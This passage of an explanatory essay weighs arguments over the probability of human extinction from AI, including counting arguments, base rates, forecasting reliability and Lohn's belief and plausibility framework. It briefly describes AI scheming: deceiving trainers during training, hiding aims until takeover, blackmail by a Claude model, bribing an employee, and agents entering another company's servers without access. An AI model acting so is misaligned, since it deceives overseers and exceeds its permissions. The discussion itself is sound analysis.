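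*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* accepts that today's AIs are mostly helpful, but argues that a system with strange motives would also be helpful in ordinary conditions. If this is right, ordinary good behaviour has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly reassure us. The paper gives more attention to unusual cases, such as blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

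All this makes the first premise plausible. But an unintended goal need not be deadly, so the argument needs the second premise to get from unintended goals to catastrophe.

### The counting argument

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to pursue something that seems pointless and alien to us. Even without hating anyone, it could use the land, energy and materials that people need to live, and human extinction would be a side effect.

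The usual support for this is a counting argument. Only a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible goals are compatible with our survival. Unless we have good reason to think that training selects for that fraction, we should expect the AI's goal to lie outside it. Ignorance is therefore supposed to raise the estimate, just as someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets, and knows nothing else about the draw, should be almost certain of losing.

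A counting argument treats an outcome as likely because most possible goals lead to it, which works only if each goal is equally likely, like the tickets in a lottery. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that training doesn't draw goals evenly from all possible goals. They were answering the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument concerns schemers, AIs that pretend to share our aims during training so that they can pursue their own later. On this argument, training should produce a schemer, other things being equal, because many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas a well-behaved AI without such a motive needs fairly specific goals.

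Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. If researchers train a neural network to add two numbers of up to four digits, there are 100 million possible pairs, of which they might use 992 for training. A network could get those 992 sums right and give any answers to the rest. The number of possible sets of answers has more than 430 million digits, and in nearly all of these sets, most of the remaining answers are wrong. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would have practically no chance of learning to add. But when Caballero and colleagues ran this experiment in 2022, their networks did learn to add pairs that weren't in the training data.

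Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad networks exist by deliberately producing some that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many were close neighbours of the good networks that ordinary training finds. So training is much more likely to produce some networks than others, and a count of networks that ignores this can be wildly wrong.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody can't justify a number that low, because refuting an argument for scheming only returns us to what we believed before we heard it. One of their other reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. This is some evidence against scheming, but hardly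 enough to justify odds of 999 to 1 against it.

In the comments under the essay, Evan Hubinger and the researcher John Wentworth defended a corrected counting argument. A neural network is a long list of numbers, and many different lists produce the same behaviour. Far more lists produce a simple behaviour, such as adding correctly, than a complicated one, such as adding correctly 992 times and then answering at random. If we count lists instead of behaviours, we should expect the network to learn to add, which it does, so the parody fails. But a simple goal needn't be good for us. One commenter suggested that the simplest possible goal might be something like "blackness", which would be no use to us.

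Another commenter was unconvinced and cited an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2023. They trained an AI on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the AI learned the intended one.

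That remedy worked because an AI with the wrong goal made mistakes that training could correct. An AI that knew it was in training and could plan ahead might collect the coin whatever its goal, to avoid having that goal changed. We could then infer almost nothing about its goal from its good performance. This is the best answer to Belrose and Pope, but it assumes an AI that is already able and inclined to deceive its trainers. The commenter who made the point accepted that the counting argument gives negligible evidence of doom if other considerations rule out such scheming. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal beyond its patterns of behaviour, in which case there would be no hidden goals to count.

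Spreading belief evenly over the options gives different answers depending on how we list them. It can also mislead because something rare among the possibilities can be common among the results. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the example of legs. Only a minute fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that produces AIs that spare humans as easily as evolution produces legs.

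A commenter on that post, williawa, defended the counting argument but thought the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training. williawa's off-the-cuff estimate of the chance that a superintelligent network would be friendly was vanishingly small for a random network, about 20% for one that starts from a model like today's, and perhaps 50% after further training. Someone can therefore accept the counting argument and still be far from certain of doom.

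People who reject the argument can still worry about catastrophe. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, criticised counting arguments in a memo on his website, TurnTrout, but his P(doom) is 25%, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

Mixed goals also complicate the second premise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI to have many preferences. If one of these weakly favoured keeping humans alive, a superintelligent AI might be able to satisfy it using few of its resources. They could reply, as their junk food example suggests, that the AI might prefer a substitute. For instance, a system that liked satisfied users might find something that gave it more of what it liked than real people do. That is possible, but it is a guess about the details of an unknown mind, and anyone who knows so little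 about those details should find it hard to be 97% sure.

### Whether the more capable side wins

The book's chapter on a conflict with superintelligent AI is titled "We'd Lose". In their *Resources for Chapter 6*, Yudkowsky and Soares more cautiously describe trying to counter, contain or keep up with such systems as "a dicey affair".

Chess favours the better player because both sides can see the whole board and the rules never change. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* includes the objection that the real world is far less predictable. Even someone much more intelligent than a meteorologist would struggle to predict the weather a year ahead much better than the meteorologist could. On this view, superior intelligence helps on average over a long time but might not decide a single struggle for control of the world. The objection is weaker if the AI can choose when to act. It could make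 itself useful, acquire resources and wait until the odds were good, although waiting would also give people more time to notice what it was doing.

The AI wouldn't have to be better than us at everything. Stockfish beats every human, yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions in which the engine fails to see that its extra pieces will lead only to a draw.

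Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The third is easy to miss when the premises are all about the finished system. Before that system is built, developers might learn to detect unwanted goals in weaker ones, or an accident might frighten governments into acting. The argument holds only if such efforts fail or never happen.

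### What a conclusion above 90% requires

If the three premises together guarantee extinction once someone builds superintelligent AI, the probability of extinction is at least the probability that all three are true. That probability is the credence in the first premise, times the credence in the second given the first, times the credence in the third given the first two. The table assumes, for illustration, that all three credences are equal.

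| Credence in each premise | Credence in all three |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 96.6% | just over 90% |
| 99% | 97% |

A person who is 90% sure of each of the three premises should therefore be only 73% sure that all of them are true. If she is 90% sure of one, this argument can't make her more than 90% sure of extinction, even if she is certain of the other two. To be 90% sure of extinction, she would need to be about 96.6% sure of each premise, or about 95.7% if she thinks there would still be a 20% risk of extinction were a premise false.

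The second premise has the weakest support. Someone who gave it 50%, and the other two 97% each, would get about 47%. That is far less confident than the book's title, but it would still mean that building superintelligent AI has a nearly even chance of killing everyone.

### Five routes to extinction

Many people who hear that AI could kill everyone ask how. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, answer by sorting the possible disasters according to who, if anyone, intends to kill. They use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, and tell a story for each of five routes:

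- **No one:** Robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber humans as workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve.
- **States:** Armies hand their borders over to drone fleets with automatic red lines. One violation triggers a chain of counterattacks that leads to a global war.
- **Institutions:** A robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen, and its attempt to bargain with a private vaccine fails.
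- **Individuals:** Small groups who want humanity dead rehearse the attack in simulated worlds until it works.
- **AI itself:** A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into handing over a more general system. The two take control, and eventually harvest the biosphere, humans included, for materials.

Every omnicide must fit at least one of these categories. Some fit several, so Critch and Tsimerman assign each case to the first category it fits, which keeps the categories from overlapping and lets their probabilities be added. If each of the five categories had a hypothetical 2% probability, the total would be 10%, and completely preventing one would still leave 8%.

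Yudkowsky and Soares's three premises mainly concern the last route. The drones in the second story could do exactly what their governments asked, and the robots that make the pathogen could obey the company perfectly. A reader who rejects the counting argument therefore still has to estimate the risk from the other routes.

The number of routes doesn't make the total probability large, however. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and dividing the same set of disasters into fifty categories wouldn't make extinction any more likely. Each story is also much less probable than its category because it includes more details. The taxonomy is mostly useful for checking whether an estimate has left something out. Even a complete estimate of omnicide would leave out lasting disempowerment.

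### Gowers takes up the arguments

In 2026 Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he would leave mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then asked Timothy Gowers, an earlier Fields medallist, to join the scientific advisory panel of his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed because he didn't know how worried he should be.

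Until recently he had worried about climate change instead. He had partly avoided reading about AI risk because he was afraid of what he might feel obliged to do if he came to believe in it. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He mainly argued there that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares's chess analogy suggests one reply, since Stockfish reliably steers games towards checkmate whether or not we call that wanting.

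Gowers now thinks he had offered little more than "layer-1" arguments, the ones that occur to people when they first think about a subject. Other people have rejoinders to these, which have rejoinders in turn, and anyone who dismisses the risk should at least know the next layer. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. But he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position on the risk. We can infer from his change of mind that he finds the arguments worth answering, which is compatible with any row of the table above.

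He doesn't need a high estimate to support Tsimerman's project. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

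## The case that a low estimate is justified

Some people know the arguments for catastrophe and still put the risk well below 1%. The median superforecaster in the study mentioned earlier put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at 0.38%. A commenter in an online discussion of AI risk guessed a much lower figure, about a one in ten million chance that humanity dies out from any cause in the next ten years.

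The commenter started from a base rate, meaning how often something happens in similar cases. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its risk of extinction is about one in 100,000 per decade. Mammal species usually die out because of competition from other species or a changing climate. The commenter thought humans are far less vulnerable to both because they live all over the globe, and so lowered the figure a hundredfold.

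### How long humans have lasted

How long humans have survived also limits how high the natural risk of extinction can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates this limit without relying on a list of hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so a risk that high is unlikely but possible.

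The bounds get tighter if we start counting earlier:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk that makes survival a one in ten event | Yearly risk that makes it one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

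Only survivors can do this calculation, which is the same problem Tegmark and Bostrom found in the argument about colliders. To account for this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled a species that has to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If the yearly risk were very high, most of the few species that got that far would have done so early, and would have only a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low risk. In their simplest model, correcting for survivorship changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if developing science early was practically impossible, which they consider implausible.

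### A hazard our ancestors never faced

These bounds cover only hazards that have stayed constant or declined, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say the bounds offer no guarantee about new ones. Our ancestors' chance of surviving 200,000 years without superintelligent AI was the same whether such AI would be deadly or harmless. The likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes's theorem their survival shouldn't change our credence in either possibility.

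New hazards can easily exceed the natural rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's 1962 estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest bound in the table. The fossil record is also less comforting on competition, since our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. The commenter's reason for discounting competition, that no other species threatens us, would not apply to superintelligent AI, which would be a competitor more capable than we are.

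Defenders of the base rate can reply that every feared hazard is new to the people who fear it, and that we still need a starting estimate. The commenter was willing to adopt a much higher estimate given strong evidence, such as an AI catastrophe that killed a million people within a year, or a quantitative model with inputs from real data. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but someone who puts the probability of extinction from all causes at one in ten million is already almost certain that AI won't cause it, and a base rate drawn from mammals can't justify that certainty.

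A more relevant base rate would count feared technologies instead of species. Suppose people had feared that each of 50 earlier technologies (an invented number) would end humanity. If each had carried a 10% risk, our chance of surviving them all would have been about 0.5%, so the record would count strongly against a risk that high. If each had carried a 1% risk, the chance would have been about 60%, so our survival would not be surprising. For that chance to fall to one in ten, as in the third column of the table, we would need about 230 technologies at 1% each, or 2,300 at 0.1%. The history of technology can therefore support rejecting a high estimate, provided AI resembles the earlier technologies, but it includes too few feared technologies to establish a very low one.

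### Dividing by 41

The other arguments for a low estimate are about AI itself. The woman in the earlier example put the chance of superintelligent AI arriving this century at 70% and her total risk of existential catastrophe at 4.1%. To get down to 0.1%, she would have to divide that risk by 41. Four independent arguments could together do this if each divided the risk by about 2.5, and even modest doubts can reduce it by that much. I think this is the most persuasive feature of the case for a low estimate.

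### Killing everyone is difficult

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, which is known for its national security research, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than AI doom. He and his colleagues examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause, and that pandemics were a bigger threat than the other two.

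One reason for a low estimate is that people live in so many places. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments we inhabit, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and defeat our attempts to respond. An AI also needs electricity, cooling, chips and technicians. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* (2026) argues that a true superintelligence might see that destroying this support would be self-defeating.

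In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it, as many genocides have shown. It also argued that an AI in permanent control could wait until robots ran the power stations and chip factories. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore protects us mainly while people are still in charge.

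This argument lowers the probability of extinction given that an AI turns against us, but does little to lower the probability of lasting disempowerment. Suppose the woman's 4.1% was half extinction and half disempowerment. To get the extinction half down to 0.1%, she would have to believe that physical obstacles would prevent extinction in about 95% of the cases where she had expected it. Even if they prevented it in every case, her estimate of the total risk would still be about 2%.

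The argument also can't depend on today's AI being harmless. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reported that AI could do considerable damage if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers without anyone granting them access. Hacking one company is very far from killing everyone, so the physical argument still holds, but we can no longer assume that an AI has only the access people give it.

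### Time to notice and react

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who objected to existential risk probabilities, offer a broader reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. The AI program AlphaZero could learn games by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

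Narayanan and Kapoor think both the benefits and the dangers of AI arise mainly when people deploy it. An organisation will normally try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

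Accidents can also lead to rules that prevent larger ones. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. Steamboat, mining and aviation companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

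Slow deployment and early warnings both lower the conditional risk if superintelligent AI arrives, the first by keeping dangerous systems away from power and the second by giving people a reason to act. To divide the woman's risk by 41 on its own, either would have to prevent 40 out of every 41 catastrophes that would otherwise happen, or nearly 98%. To divide it by 2.5, either would have to prevent only 60%. Early warnings would achieve this if, for example, a smaller disaster came first in 80% of those cases and people responded well enough in 75% of the cases with a warning, and neither number is absurd.

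A system that hid its aims until it could win would give no warning. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and say developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help detect it. This is convincing if people with AI tools can keep up with the systems they oversee. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because humans are already close to the limit of what is possible.

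In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction about persuasion, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests, as they had noted about an earlier experiment. But it makes their more general claim that trained humans persuade about as well as anything could much harder to believe.

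The attack on Hugging Face also raises a problem for their emphasis on deployment. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the attack and found that it happened during one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations, so the harm reached another company without anyone having to adopt a product. The attack did have some effect as a warning. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards, and Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticised the "frenzied debate and political scrambling" that autumn. But preventing a catastrophe might require a much larger response than a two-week pause.

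Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave out military AI, so their argument does little to reduce the risk from the drone war in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy. They don't try to put probabilities on their predictions or claim to know what will follow the world they describe. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and later become unlike earlier technologies. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades. If such a slow transformation eliminated all of the woman's risk before 2061, the last four decades of the century would still contribute 0.6%.

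### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

The time available to react depends partly on whether AI can rapidly improve itself. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* against the idea that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends a version of this idea, imagines a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

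Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect slower growth. One is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Another is that bottlenecks limit overall progress. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm would run at most ten times faster. Chips also need energy and factories, and transistors can't shrink forever.

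Periods of accelerating growth often end. A 1960 model extrapolated from past growth and predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad also argued that more computing power brings surprisingly small gains. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, computing power had grown exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so. METR has since provided a reasonable candidate, the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later measurements put the doubling time at about four months.

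This part of Thorstad's argument no longer holds as he wrote it, although we can still dispute whether task length measures intelligence. His main conclusion is stronger, because a few years of exponential growth don't show that growth will continue through many rounds of self-improvement, especially when companies have been spending rapidly increasing sums to sustain it. AI also still struggles with parts of the research that self-improvement would require. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 essay included in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, has two case studies in which AI agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This evidence is about current agents and could soon be outdated.

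Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design. Their argument doesn't depend on the current limits of AI agents, because even an AI that wrote perfect code would have to wait for a new power station or the results of a drug trial.

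Without an intelligence explosion, superintelligent AI is less likely to arrive soon, and people have more time to respond if it does. Thorstad adds that a slower arrival would let competing projects catch up, making it harder for one AI to take over the world. But an AI doesn't have to be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice to count as superintelligent, and it could reach that level slowly.

If the woman left her conditional risks unchanged, she would have to cut her credence in arrival this century from 70% to about 1.7% to reach a total of 0.1%. If Thorstad persuaded her only that arrival would come after 2060, she would move the whole 70% into the last period of her table, where the risk is 3%, for a total of 2.1%. To get much lower, she would also have to think the extra decades made AI safer than she had assumed.

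She also can't treat these arguments as independent. If AI improved explosively after all, people would have less time to learn from small disasters and institutions less time to test new systems, so several of her factors of 2.5 could be wrong at once.

### What a low forecast assumes about regulation

Someone might also give a low estimate because they expect governments to act. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance of effective regulation, with a 0.2% risk of existential catastrophe if it happens and an 8% risk if it doesn't (all invented numbers):

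P(C) = 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.0098

The forecaster would report a risk just under 1%, which already takes expected regulation into account. A politician who took this estimate as proof that regulation was unnecessary, and blocked it, would raise the risk to 8%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends partly on what people do. They argue that society can and must regulate AI where its use has serious consequences, and in their guide they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They oppose some drastic measures, such as trying to stop powerful AI from spreading, because they think these would concentrate power and leave society less resilient. A low overall forecast can't show whether they are right about such measures, because judging a policy requires comparing the risk with it to the risk without it.

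## The case against stating a single probability

The arguments for a low estimate tried to bring one woman's 4.1% down to 0.1%. Some critics would tell her that neither figure means much, though they have different reasons. They make three separate claims:

- Governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI extinction, because nobody can justify them.
- Ordinary probability is the wrong mathematics for a subject in which most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.
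- A rational person's credence in catastrophe may be a range instead of a number.

A person can accept any one of these claims without the others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who defend the claim about policy, object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction from AI, but not to academics making such forecasts or companies using them in their own decisions.

### What would justify a probability

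In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must explain the probabilities it acts on, unlike someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby. Their reason is that it shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden some people and companies to protect everyone from a speculative danger. They know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right, and they think all three fail for human extinction from AI.

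One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the answer by 20%. For political events, the choice of past cases matters more. Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone, which would have been the first of its kind, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep it under control.

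Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on technical progress and government, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but we couldn't infer from even a correct estimate whether people would lose control of such an AI.

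The remaining basis for a single probability is the forecaster's own judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, also says there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), so each estimate reflects one person's assessment. A good track record on other questions isn't enough to justify such an estimate, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone with a fine record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them.

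Narayanan and Kapoor add that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it, and G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. G is then wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. If the two forecast different sets of events, F would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors, she would need about a trillion.

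Fewer questions would be enough if F and G answered the same ones, because luck would then affect them equally on the 99% of questions where they agree. A similar calculation gives about 100,000 questions under either rule, but no human forecaster answers that many. G could therefore report 1% for a one-in-a-million risk, exaggerating it ten-thousandfold, and still look excellent.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0 to something that then happens, so forecasters have a reason to give estimates near the top of their range. People who worry about AI are also more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's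 freedom. Price's rule puts the burden on those who dismiss the danger, but we can't use either rule to work out whether the risk is large.

### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who has worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to state probabilities still make claims about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and a reader can't tell whether that means 1% or one in a million. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. A commenter under their essay asked how they can be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it.

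Hickman also thinks forecasts are useful when there is no obvious set of past cases to count. In December 2021, Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Their combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while news articles contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports forecasting, but the forecasters knew of many earlier wars and learned the outcome within eleven weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of that sort. In the preface to their 2026 repost, they call numerical forecasts good in general and mention that Narayanan advises a panel that makes such forecasts about AI.

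In Hickman's example about AI, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. Both would be alarmed if a cyberattack that relied on AI shut down the American power grid for a day, but the sceptic gives this a 1% chance and the worrier 80%. If it happened, the worrier would raise her estimate only slightly, perhaps to 10.2%, because she had expected something like it. The sceptic would have to raise his by a much larger factor, and Hickman has him move to one in a thousand.

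That is further than Bayes's theorem allows. He gave such an attack a 1% probability overall, so even if one were certain to precede a catastrophe, seeing the attack could raise his credence by a factor of 100 at most, to one in 10,000. If anything, the slip supports Hickman's argument, since we could find it only because she had written the numbers down.

Refusing to state a guess doesn't stop anyone from relying on one, but officials may misunderstand a guess that is stated. Lina Khan, as chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. That is about a thousand times higher than Narayanan and Kapoor would accept from an optimist. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then interpret as vague fears again.

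### A die with three hidden sides

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, wants to change the numbers that experts report. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) separates randomness, such as not knowing which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. Lohn thinks probability handles randomness well but ignorance badly, and that our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance.

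Suppose you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. At least two sides are blank, so the probability of a star is at most 4/6, which is the Plausibility. If you had to give a single probability, you might assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen and answer 1/3.

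Lohn proposes that experts report three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N) and their ignorance (I). The Belief is C, and the Plausibility is C + I, which is everything the evidence against catastrophe leaves open. He calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out I.

| Case | C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
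|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| A well-informed expert | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A mostly ignorant expert | 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts might both say the risk of an AI catastrophe is 25%. One thinks she knows nearly everything relevant and that the outcome is a matter of chance. The other has almost no evidence either way and can't rule a catastrophe out. A government might want to prepare for the danger in the first case and fund research in the second.

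The ignorant expert's 25% depends on the formula. If he split his ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety, he would get 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. For the die, an even split gives 42% instead of 33%. With so little evidence, almost all of the answer depends on the choice of formula, as it did for titotal's cosmologist. This supports Lohn's complaint about single probabilities, but it also means his triplets don't determine which probability to use when someone needs one.

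Lohn applies the same idea to a study in which sceptics put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned experts put it at 25%. The sceptics could have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doesn't claim that they thought this. Their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, and nobody asked them the questions that would have separated the two disagreements.

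### Two experts who disagree

The theory also has rules for combining experts. Lohn's appendix takes one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of safety, and another who is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of safety. Neither admits any ignorance. He multiplies each of the first expert's numbers by each of the second's:

| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.20) | Second expert: safety (0.80) |
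|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| First expert: safety (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict is 0.29. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%.

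Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, the same result that Bayes's theorem gives with a prior of 50%. An expert who started at 50% and ended at 15% or 20% must have seen evidence against catastrophe. If the two experts' evidence is independent, combining it should give an estimate lower than either expert's.

But suppose both experts had started from a prior of 1% (an invented figure). Each must then have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and combining their evidence would give a probability of 81%. The same two opinions can therefore support 4.2% or 81%, depending on a prior that neither expert mentioned.

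Lohn recommends a different method, logarithmic pooling, for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. It resembles an average and would give about 17% here. If the experts had meant their remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance rather than confidence in safety, the combined Belief would be 32% and the Plausibility 100%.

Lohn admits that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming. He also says that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts may be worse at estimating them because they have had less practice. He recommends only that policymakers keep asking for the probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. Those questions would be useful even to someone who never adopts the mathematics.

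### Credences that are ranges

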